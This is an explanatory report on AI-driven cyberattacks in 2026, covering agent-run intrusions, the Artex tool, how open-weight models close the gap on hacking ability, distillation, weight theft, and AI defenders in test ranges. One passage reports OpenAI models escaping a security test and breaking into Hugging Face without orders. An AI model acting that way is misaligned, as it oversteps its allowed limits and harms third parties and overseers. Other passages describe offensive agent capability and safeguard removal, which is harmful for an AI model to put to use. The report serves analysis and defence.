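Dream would not name the government or share its data with Reuters. The Financial Times identified the targets as Taiwanese, and the day after Dream's publication Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged an attack on government agencies in July. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry considered the matter fully investigated and that the affected agencies had dealt with it. The ministry's statement did not confirm Dream's figures, so their only source is still Dream, which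 sells security products to governments.

Accounts differ on how far the agents got. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, wrote that the operation moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. AsiaOne reported only that the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, which can be done without breaking in. Neither account shows that the agents reached the controls of a power plant.

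The degree of autonomy is also in dispute. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) makes the strongest claim in its title, but its text describes "minimal human steering". Taiwan's ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, pointed out that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. The ministry's description is safer because Dream worked from the agents' files, which would record what the agents did in more detail than anything a person did elsewhere.

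Nobody has officially attributed the attack to China. The ministry spoke only of an "overseas source", and OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that Dream blamed no specific actor. The suspicion of Chinese involvement rests partly on language. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that internal messages connected with the hacking tool were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the Traditional script used in Taiwan. This suggests that the operator was not Taiwanese, but Singapore also uses the simplified script, and the writer could have been a criminal or contractor rather than a government officer.

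### Artex

Artex is a program that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion, using whichever AI model the operator connects to it. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, developed it, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Li published it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for testing defences, and hackers adopted it within weeks. He took it down in October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

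Two campaigns account for most of the known harm. In one, criminals attacked South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information on about 67,000 people, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). In the other, hackers compromised the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and tried to use the service to reach ConnectWise's customers. The FBI counted attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of those customers' accounts, though presumably far fewer were broken into.

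Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group that has been active since 2021 and that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the group's attempts against hundreds of organisations failed, but it gained powerful, lasting access to the cloud systems of many of them. Several times, it got privileged access, which lets an intruder change settings and reach data that ordinary users cannot, less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The victims included government bodies and companies in defence, aerospace and energy.

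Amazon found a third kind of operation, in which groups linked to China stole credentials for AI services and used the stolen accounts to run the search for more credentials, so the victims were in effect paying for further attacks.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool and says it accelerated their "existing workflows". Artex typically tries known exploits against systems whose owners have not installed available patches. This is far less sophisticated than what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. A human team with enough time could do the same, but Artex can try many targets very quickly. Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, said that users of such tools give up stealth and depth for speed.

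### The breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to break into US government systems. Officials had suspected China the month before and had since grown more confident, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). Three systems were involved, and the agencies have confirmed more about some than others.

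The Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed an intrusion into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse publicly available information. The intrusion exposed some unclassified data, according to a person familiar with the response cited in YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026). A US official told the Associated Press that no classified information was involved in the CIA case, although the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* calls the systems classified. The Agriculture Department acknowledged on 20 November that its farm payment applications had gone offline because of a cyber threat. People briefed on the case told CNN that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use nationwide,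 but the FBI has said nothing publicly about it.

Officials told the Times they suspected China because of the use of Artex, other forensic details, and the choice of targets. The use of Artex alone does not identify the attackers, because North Korean groups and criminal gangs use it too. The choice of targets is consistent with Chinese intelligence, but also with other governments. The other forensic details might be decisive, but officials have not published them. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, found that activity on a server the hackers appeared to rent matched the Chinese working day. China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, so the working hours narrow the hackers' possible locations but do not prove they were in China.

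Some evidence points the other way. Officials and researchers told the Times that so many successful break-ins at once would be unusual for Chinese operators. That could mean someone else was responsible, or that AI had changed how Chinese operators work. The officials did not say whether the hackers belonged to China's civilian intelligence service, its military or a private contractor.

China denies involvement. Pavithran reports in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations "politically motivated disinformation". There is some reason to be cautious about early official claims. In August, the US Justice Department corrected its announcement that Chinese hackers had broken into the Senate and the Federal Reserve, saying that they had targeted both but breached neither.

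The attribution is plausible, and US agencies may hold better evidence than they have shown. But the public case rests on unnamed officials, Reuters could not verify the Times report, and no agency has formally accused China. In its November alert, the FBI did not connect Artex with these breaches. In another notice on 5 December, it warned of AI-driven attacks on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October, but named no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

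### Binance and Hugging Face

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the costliest recent theft involving AI. The AI tool involved belonged to Binance. The hackers took nearly 80 times as much as thieves stole from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The FBI formally blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). No named agency has yet formally accused anyone of the breaches of the US agencies.

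Binance's own investigation, which Futurism described in November, found that the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of the exchange's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that only the hijacking of the tool was new and that the rest of the operation needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence of what AI can do for an attacker. It does show that giving an AI tool access to a company's systems creates a new target for intruders.

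Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published in the same month as the theft, found that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, some much further than others. This does not establish that AI helped them plan or carry out the theft.

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without orders from any state or criminal.

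### Speed, scale and damage

The evidence that AI-run attacks are fast is fairly good. Microsoft and the FBI both describe intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours, and Anthropic's logs recorded requests made faster than any human could type. However, the three-hour figure comes from the quickest cases, and neither Microsoft nor the FBI has published an average or a comparison with human teams attacking similar targets. The evidence that AI-run attacks operate at scale is also good, as long as attempts are counted separately from successes. Storm-0940 attacked hundreds of organisations and failed against most of them, but the number of attempts was high enough that it still had many victims.

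The harm is familiar, since spies copied personnel files and criminals stole customer data long before they had AI agents. The closest thing to disruption is the shutdown of the farm payment applications, but public accounts do not make clear whether the hackers caused it directly or the department switched the applications off to protect them. In August the NSA warned that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated exploits against critical industrial technology, according to Greig's article on SilkParasite, but the warning did not describe any successful sabotage. Booz Allen's AI agents have moved industrial equipment in a laboratory, so the lack of sabotage cases probably has more to do with attackers' aims or the obstacles in real plants than with a basic inability of the models.

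The public record undercounts AI-run attacks and probably overrepresents noisy ones, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Anthropic could see the campaign it reported because the hackers used Anthropic's own service, and Dream and Hunt.io had the attackers' files. Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, and it sometimes leaves its own name in the traffic. A careful group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would give defenders none of these advantages.

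Reporting is also biased toward overstating AI's role. Security companies attract customers by finding AI in an attack, and a victim may prefer to blame a new weapon rather than its own failure to install a patch. Official figures cannot yet correct for either bias. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the FBI's December notice gave no count of incidents and made clear that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

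## How quickly do these abilities spread to other states and to criminals?

The harm that tools like Artex can do depends partly on which AI models hackers can get. In 2026, hacking abilities that first appeared in closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, typically reached freely downloadable models four to seven months later.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them has the model. Publishing the weights therefore spreads the model's abilities most completely. A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation, and spies can steal weights that a company keeps secret. Cheaper models keep improving until they can do work that once needed the most expensive ones.

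### The lag between closed and open-weight models

AISI estimates the lag by finding a closed model that scores about the same as an open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model AISI had tested. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On one range, The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then made no further progress. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it had few of them.

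In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI estimated in February that time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best closed model can complete tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the best open-weight model can. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the ratio is 1.8 to 2.8.

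Some open-weight models lag behind the top US models in cyberattack ability. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2 per cent overall in a British and American assessment, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 failed in all 41 attempts to build the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The strongest models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

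Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), posted on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on Doing Life, a simulated small company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that the harder version started the models outside the network, with no login details. The lag between the two releases was about four and a half months, still within the range AISI gave in July.

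AISI ran so few attempts that "comparable" means only that it could not tell the two models apart. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. AISI also did not test K3.1 Pro on building exploits, which had been K3's greatest weakness. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts at Zero Energy, which the two Astra models had solved.

### Time to prepare

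AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. While the strongest models are closed, their developers can watch for misuse and shut down accounts, and organisations with access can use the models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the same abilities without a developer monitoring them.

Defenders who get access late or never have less time to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected, because GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so OpenAI could still control who used it. No one had that control over K3.1 Pro once its weights were public. AISI published its results after that release, so defenders who had waited for official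 confirmation had no time left to prepare for that level of ability.

The next level is the ability to take over a network like Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, and if the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation from a few models, and AISI considers the future of the lag uncertain. But according to Martin, the NCSC also thinks open-weight models will probably reach the level of the current best closed ones during 2027.

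### Why companies publish weights, and why they cannot take them back

A hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its needs, and pay only for computing. The developer cannot later change or withdraw that copy. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings, and AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

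The same independence means that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, even if it discovers a dangerous ability a month later, and that users can remove the model's safeguards. AISI therefore regards the release of a model that is very good at hacking as a permanent risk of misuse. A company can correct a mistake with a closed model, so the case for caution before release is much stronger for open weights.

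Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing material related to cyber attacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained on the full data and 33.3 per cent for K3. The released version thus kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that a model good at programming can work out much of what it needs for hacking. K3.1 Pro also did not refuse any of AISI's tasks.

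### Cheaper models and repeated attempts

At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro was much weaker on The Last Ones, so its low price is more useful for simple jobs that an attacker wants to repeat many times.

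A successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If a failed attempt costs the same, each success would cost about $140 at a 30% success rate and $420 at a 10% success rate, and a criminal gang could easily afford either.

CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes research by the security company XBOW on models below the top rank, some of them open-weight. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that six months earlier such a model would have lost track of a long, complex task. By August such models could stay on task, and because they were cheap, users could run them for longer and sometimes get better results than with the leading model.

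Running the largest open-weight models is harder than downloading them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. A government can buy suitable machines, subject to export controls on AI chips, but most criminals would have to rent computing power from a company that might notice them. Smaller open-weight models avoid this obstacle.

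### Distillation

Distillation is a standard way to make a cheaper model. A developer has a strong model answer many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers, which takes much less time and money than building the same abilities independently. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service.

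In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic competes with all four companies. It says models built from such exchanges are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

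In September, the US government made a broader accusation in a joint advisory (2026) by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory names six Chinese companies, calls distillation the core of their development strategy, and says the Chinese government "likely" knows about it. It alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory makes at least one dating error, listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the American disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

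Distillation may not spread much hacking ability. The technology site The Decoder argues that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a competitor collecting Claude's answers would get few examples of them. This would explain why K3 matched leading models on ordinary benchmarks but did badly on exploits. K3.1 Pro then made up much of the difference in three months. Either Moonshot developed the ability largely by itself, or general programming skill, some of it possibly distilled, carried over to hacking. In both cases, blocking answers about cyberattacks would not have been enough to stop the spread.

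### Stealing the weights

Theft could eliminate the lag. A thief who copied the weights of a company's best model would immediately have all its abilities, perhaps before its release, and could remove the safeguards.

The research institute RAND has a five-level scale for how well AI companies protect their model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Levels 4 and 5 are for defence against states. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that RAND's reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post.

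Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders could miss both defences and weaknesses. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point. In its August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could stop them. The conclusion about Anthropic therefore does not depend on anonymous sources. The public evidence about OpenAI is weaker and comes mainly from the newspaper report and from Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies.

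Better protection would slow the companies down. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen's recommendations include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting what employees can access. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors, which supports former deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger's view that the government should require AI companies to do more. The December reports describe weak protection but do not claim that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights.

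### Can beginners use them?

AISI's tests show what a model can do when experts set it up. To find out how much AI helps less skilled people, AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Only half had access to AI, but all attempted the same three simulated attacks from beginning to end.

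AI made no statistically significant difference to how many participants finished the challenges. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps by giving them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

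The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 78 people in each group and success rates near one half, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 22 percentage points or more. Comparisons within one skill level involve even fewer people.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The trial used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants consulted them as chatbots. It did not include Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, the Astra models or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

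RAND's follow-up overturned the practical conclusion within a month of publication. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, while people in the trial had eight hours, and it solved all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process hung.

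The follow-up had no control group, its targets had no active defenders, and researchers rather than novices operated the agent. It is still strong evidence that the barrier has fallen, because the agent did what participants in the trial could not do even with a chatbot's help. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already break into many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

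### Who gains most

Novices gain the most relative to their earlier abilities, but they probably have the least effect on relations between states. They have no intelligence service to identify which networks are worth entering, and they may still be unable to breach well-defended targets.

Criminal groups benefit more from low prices than from the best models. They can attack thousands of organisations and make money from the few that have neglected their security, as the users of Artex did in South Korea. A six-month-old open-weight model may be good enough for them.

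Smaller states may see the largest change in their international position. Until recently, a government without trained hackers had to recruit them or buy tools from specialists. It can now run K3.1 Pro privately, whatever the US government decides about closed models. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, but such an order cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded. These states still need people who can choose targets and use what they steal.

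The United States and China gain the least new ability from open weights, because they already have skilled hackers and companies that build leading models. AI lets them run more operations at once, and they can use new abilities months before others do. If one stole the other's best weights, it could close any remaining gap between them almost immediately.

As more groups use the same models, attacks become harder to attribute, because the model used reveals less about who used it. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model build on the progress a different model had made in attacking the same system. An investigator who found traces of both might mistake two unrelated intruders for one.

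## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Software owners can use the same models as attackers, and AI has already helped owners find far more flaws than they used to. Whether this makes them safer depends on how quickly they fix the flaws, and the record on fixing them is much weaker.

### The race between exploit and fix

A software flaw becomes dangerous once somebody finds it and an attacker builds an exploit for it. Meanwhile, the software's maker writes a fix, or patch, which everyone who runs the software has to install. An attacker can often do all of their work alone, but the defence depends on thousands of separate organisations, each of which installs the patch in its own time.

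AI can speed up every step of attack and defense, so the outcome depends on which steps speed up most. Suppose an attacker and a system's owner learn of a flaw on the same day. The attacker has an exploit after 20 days and the owner installs a fix after 30, which leaves the system exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 1 day and nothing else changes, the exposure grows to 29 days. If AI also cuts the owner's time to 3 days, the exposure shrinks to 2 days, less than before either side had AI.

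Defenders do not have to speed up more than attackers to benefit. If both sides in the example became ten times faster, the exposure would fall from 10 days to 1. Attackers also have less time left to save, since an exploit that takes one day to build can get at most one day faster, while an owner who takes 30 days to install a fix can still save 29. But installing a fix is harder to speed up than building an exploit, because it takes testing, permission and often a shutdown, whereas building an exploit takes mostly computing.

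Attackers and defenders seldom start working on a flaw at the same time. If an attacker finds it first and keeps quiet, the owner has no reason to start on a fix. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites RAND research in which zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. When a defender finds the flaw first, the industry's convention is to keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which is less likely when many people have similar models.

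### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into looking for flaws. In their model, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, at random and independently. Each flaw the attacker finds has a 1 − D/N chance of being unknown to the defender, so the attacker can expect to hold A × (1 − D/N) zero-days, as long as neither side's effort exceeds N.

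Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally hard for flaws in a system that has 100. If each finds 10, few will be the same, and the attacker will have about 9 zero-days, or flaws the defender hasn't found. If each finds 50, the attacker will have about 25. The number then falls, to about 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. More effort therefore favours attack at first and defence later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one covers the whole front.

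An AI tool that makes it easier to search for flaws has the same effect as more effort from both sides, so the model predicts that attackers will gain for a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe still call the short-run effect ambiguous. Automated tools may be more likely than human researchers to find the same flaws as each other, and in the model this overlap helps the defender.

They state three assumptions. The first two are that flaws are discovered independently and that the number found grows in proportion to effort, and they report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to either. The third, that no new flaws appear during the search, is harder to relax. They conclude that the long run favours defence if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones. AI also writes code, some of it faulty. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access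 for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that even AI-written patches can introduce new security risks.

In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender has found it. That is a fair approximation for a web browser that updates itself overnight, but a poor one for a hospital scanner, a factory controller or electricity substation equipment. Such machines can stay in service for decades. The maker may have stopped writing patches, and the operator may have to turn away patients or halt production to install one.

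Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula can be extended to this case, though they do not work it out themselves. If owners install fixes for only a share q of the flaws that defenders find, the attacker keeps A × (1 − qD/N) usable flaws. With 100 flaws and q at 40 per cent, the attacker keeps 40 when each side finds half and 60 when each finds everything. Whenever q is below one half, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker, and the later stage that favours defence never comes. Overlap between the two sides' discoveries also no longer guarantees protection, since the attacker can use a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed. Artex already relies mostly on such flaws.

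### What Glasswing and Daybreak have found

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that gives defenders early access to strong models, so that they have some months to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, which used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. In June it added around 150 more from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*). OpenAI's Daybreak followed on 11 May (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*). It initially offered three models, ranging from the ordinary GPT-5.5 to a more permissive version for approved security testing.

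The companies report finding very large numbers of flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July. That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it because companies often fix their own products without announcing each flaw.

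Daybreak's published finds are fewer but easier to judge. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists a 23-year-old flaw in the core of the OpenBSD operating system, five exploitable bugs in Chrome and more than ten in the software behind Safari. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers demonstrate unknown exploits, Mozilla also patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The timing suggests that the patch had broken their exploits. If so, the researchers using GPT-5.5 had found the same flaw as several skilled teams. That would be a real example of such overlap helping defenders, because Mozilla fixed the flaw quickly.

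### How much have they fixed?

Outsiders can see the repairs most clearly in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of reported flaws with a known patch had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between those dates, Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The true number of patches is probably higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

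VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker figure. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 (about 0.6 per cent) were marked as fixed. The comparison is too harsh because most of those findings had not yet reached the maintainers. Anthropic's own records are also inconsistent, since its dashboard shows 629 patches and its ledger 217. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked the criticism against the dashboard and found it partly correct and partly based on a misreading.

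VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the quality of the findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) looks at the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, which could mean either that most of them were of little use to attackers or that the patches arrived in time.

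A shortage of people delays patching more than difficulty writing the patches does. Somebody has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, explain it to the maintainers and test the repair. Anthropic reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

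OpenAI has tried to supply some of the missing labour through *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. More than 30 open-source projects had signed up by June. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in model credits to help organisations that support open-source maintainers, according to SecurityWeek. If maintainers have no time to review the extra AI work these credits pay for, the credits may help less than engineers would.

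None of these figures measures how many patches have been installed, and a patch protects a system only once it is installed. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular expects organisations that cannot keep up with the number of patches to end up with "a giant backlog full of good intentions", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

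Another difficulty with early access is that a good tool for testing a network is also a good tool for attacking it. Anthropic tested its safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 simulated attack tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 for customers approved for defensive work, and none for customers approved to run test attacks. With that last level of access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. For these customers, protection against misuse depends mainly on Anthropic's vetting and monitoring.

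### AI defenders against AI attackers

AISI's Zero Energy network had no defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four networks that did. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to collect hidden markers. On the other two, which resembled military training exercises, the researchers counted the machines it took over.

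These are the results with Opus 4.6 on both sides:

| Simulated network | No defender | One machine defended | Whole network defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 markers | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 markers | 18 to 21 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | not tested | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |
| Hospital group and government agency | 16 machines in about 48 h | not tested | 0 in 6 h 53 min |

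Guarding a single machine made little difference because the attacker went around it. Guarding every machine stopped the attacker completely on the two smaller networks, and a single agent controlling the whole network could do this for less than $3. On the 30-machine network, however, the defenders had made every server unreachable, which would have shut down a real company.

The attacker still won on the technology company's network, but took almost three times as long. The defender had changed the important passwords but neglected the monitoring system, and the attacker recovered the new passwords from it. The drop from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence than the delay, because an earlier undefended run had also ended with 6 after several machines crashed.

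The defender in the last row probably made a difference, though less than the table suggests. It spotted the attacker within 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later, whereas the attacker had taken three machines in a four-hour undefended session. But the undefended attacker had needed five sessions to take the 16 machines, and the researchers stopped the defended contest after less than seven hours. When alias2-mini replaced Opus 4.6, the attacker again took nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

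On the two military-style networks, each defender played only once and had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and administrators' passwords. These advantages may be fair, since a real organisation can prepare for months and holds its own passwords, although its map of its network may be out of date. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite an earlier study that set AI attackers against AI defenders in hacking contests and found no statistically significant difference between them. Opus 4.6 is much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and no comparable test has shown what happens when both attacker and defender use a model as strong as Astra.

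Alias2-mini's results suggest that basic defence may need less ability than attack. It captured nothing when attacking the smaller networks, but defended them as well as Opus 4.6 did. An organisation that is not allowed to send its data to an outside company could run a model like this on its own computers. When defending the technology company's network, however, Alias2-mini locked itself out after four hours, and the attacker did as well as if nobody had been defending.

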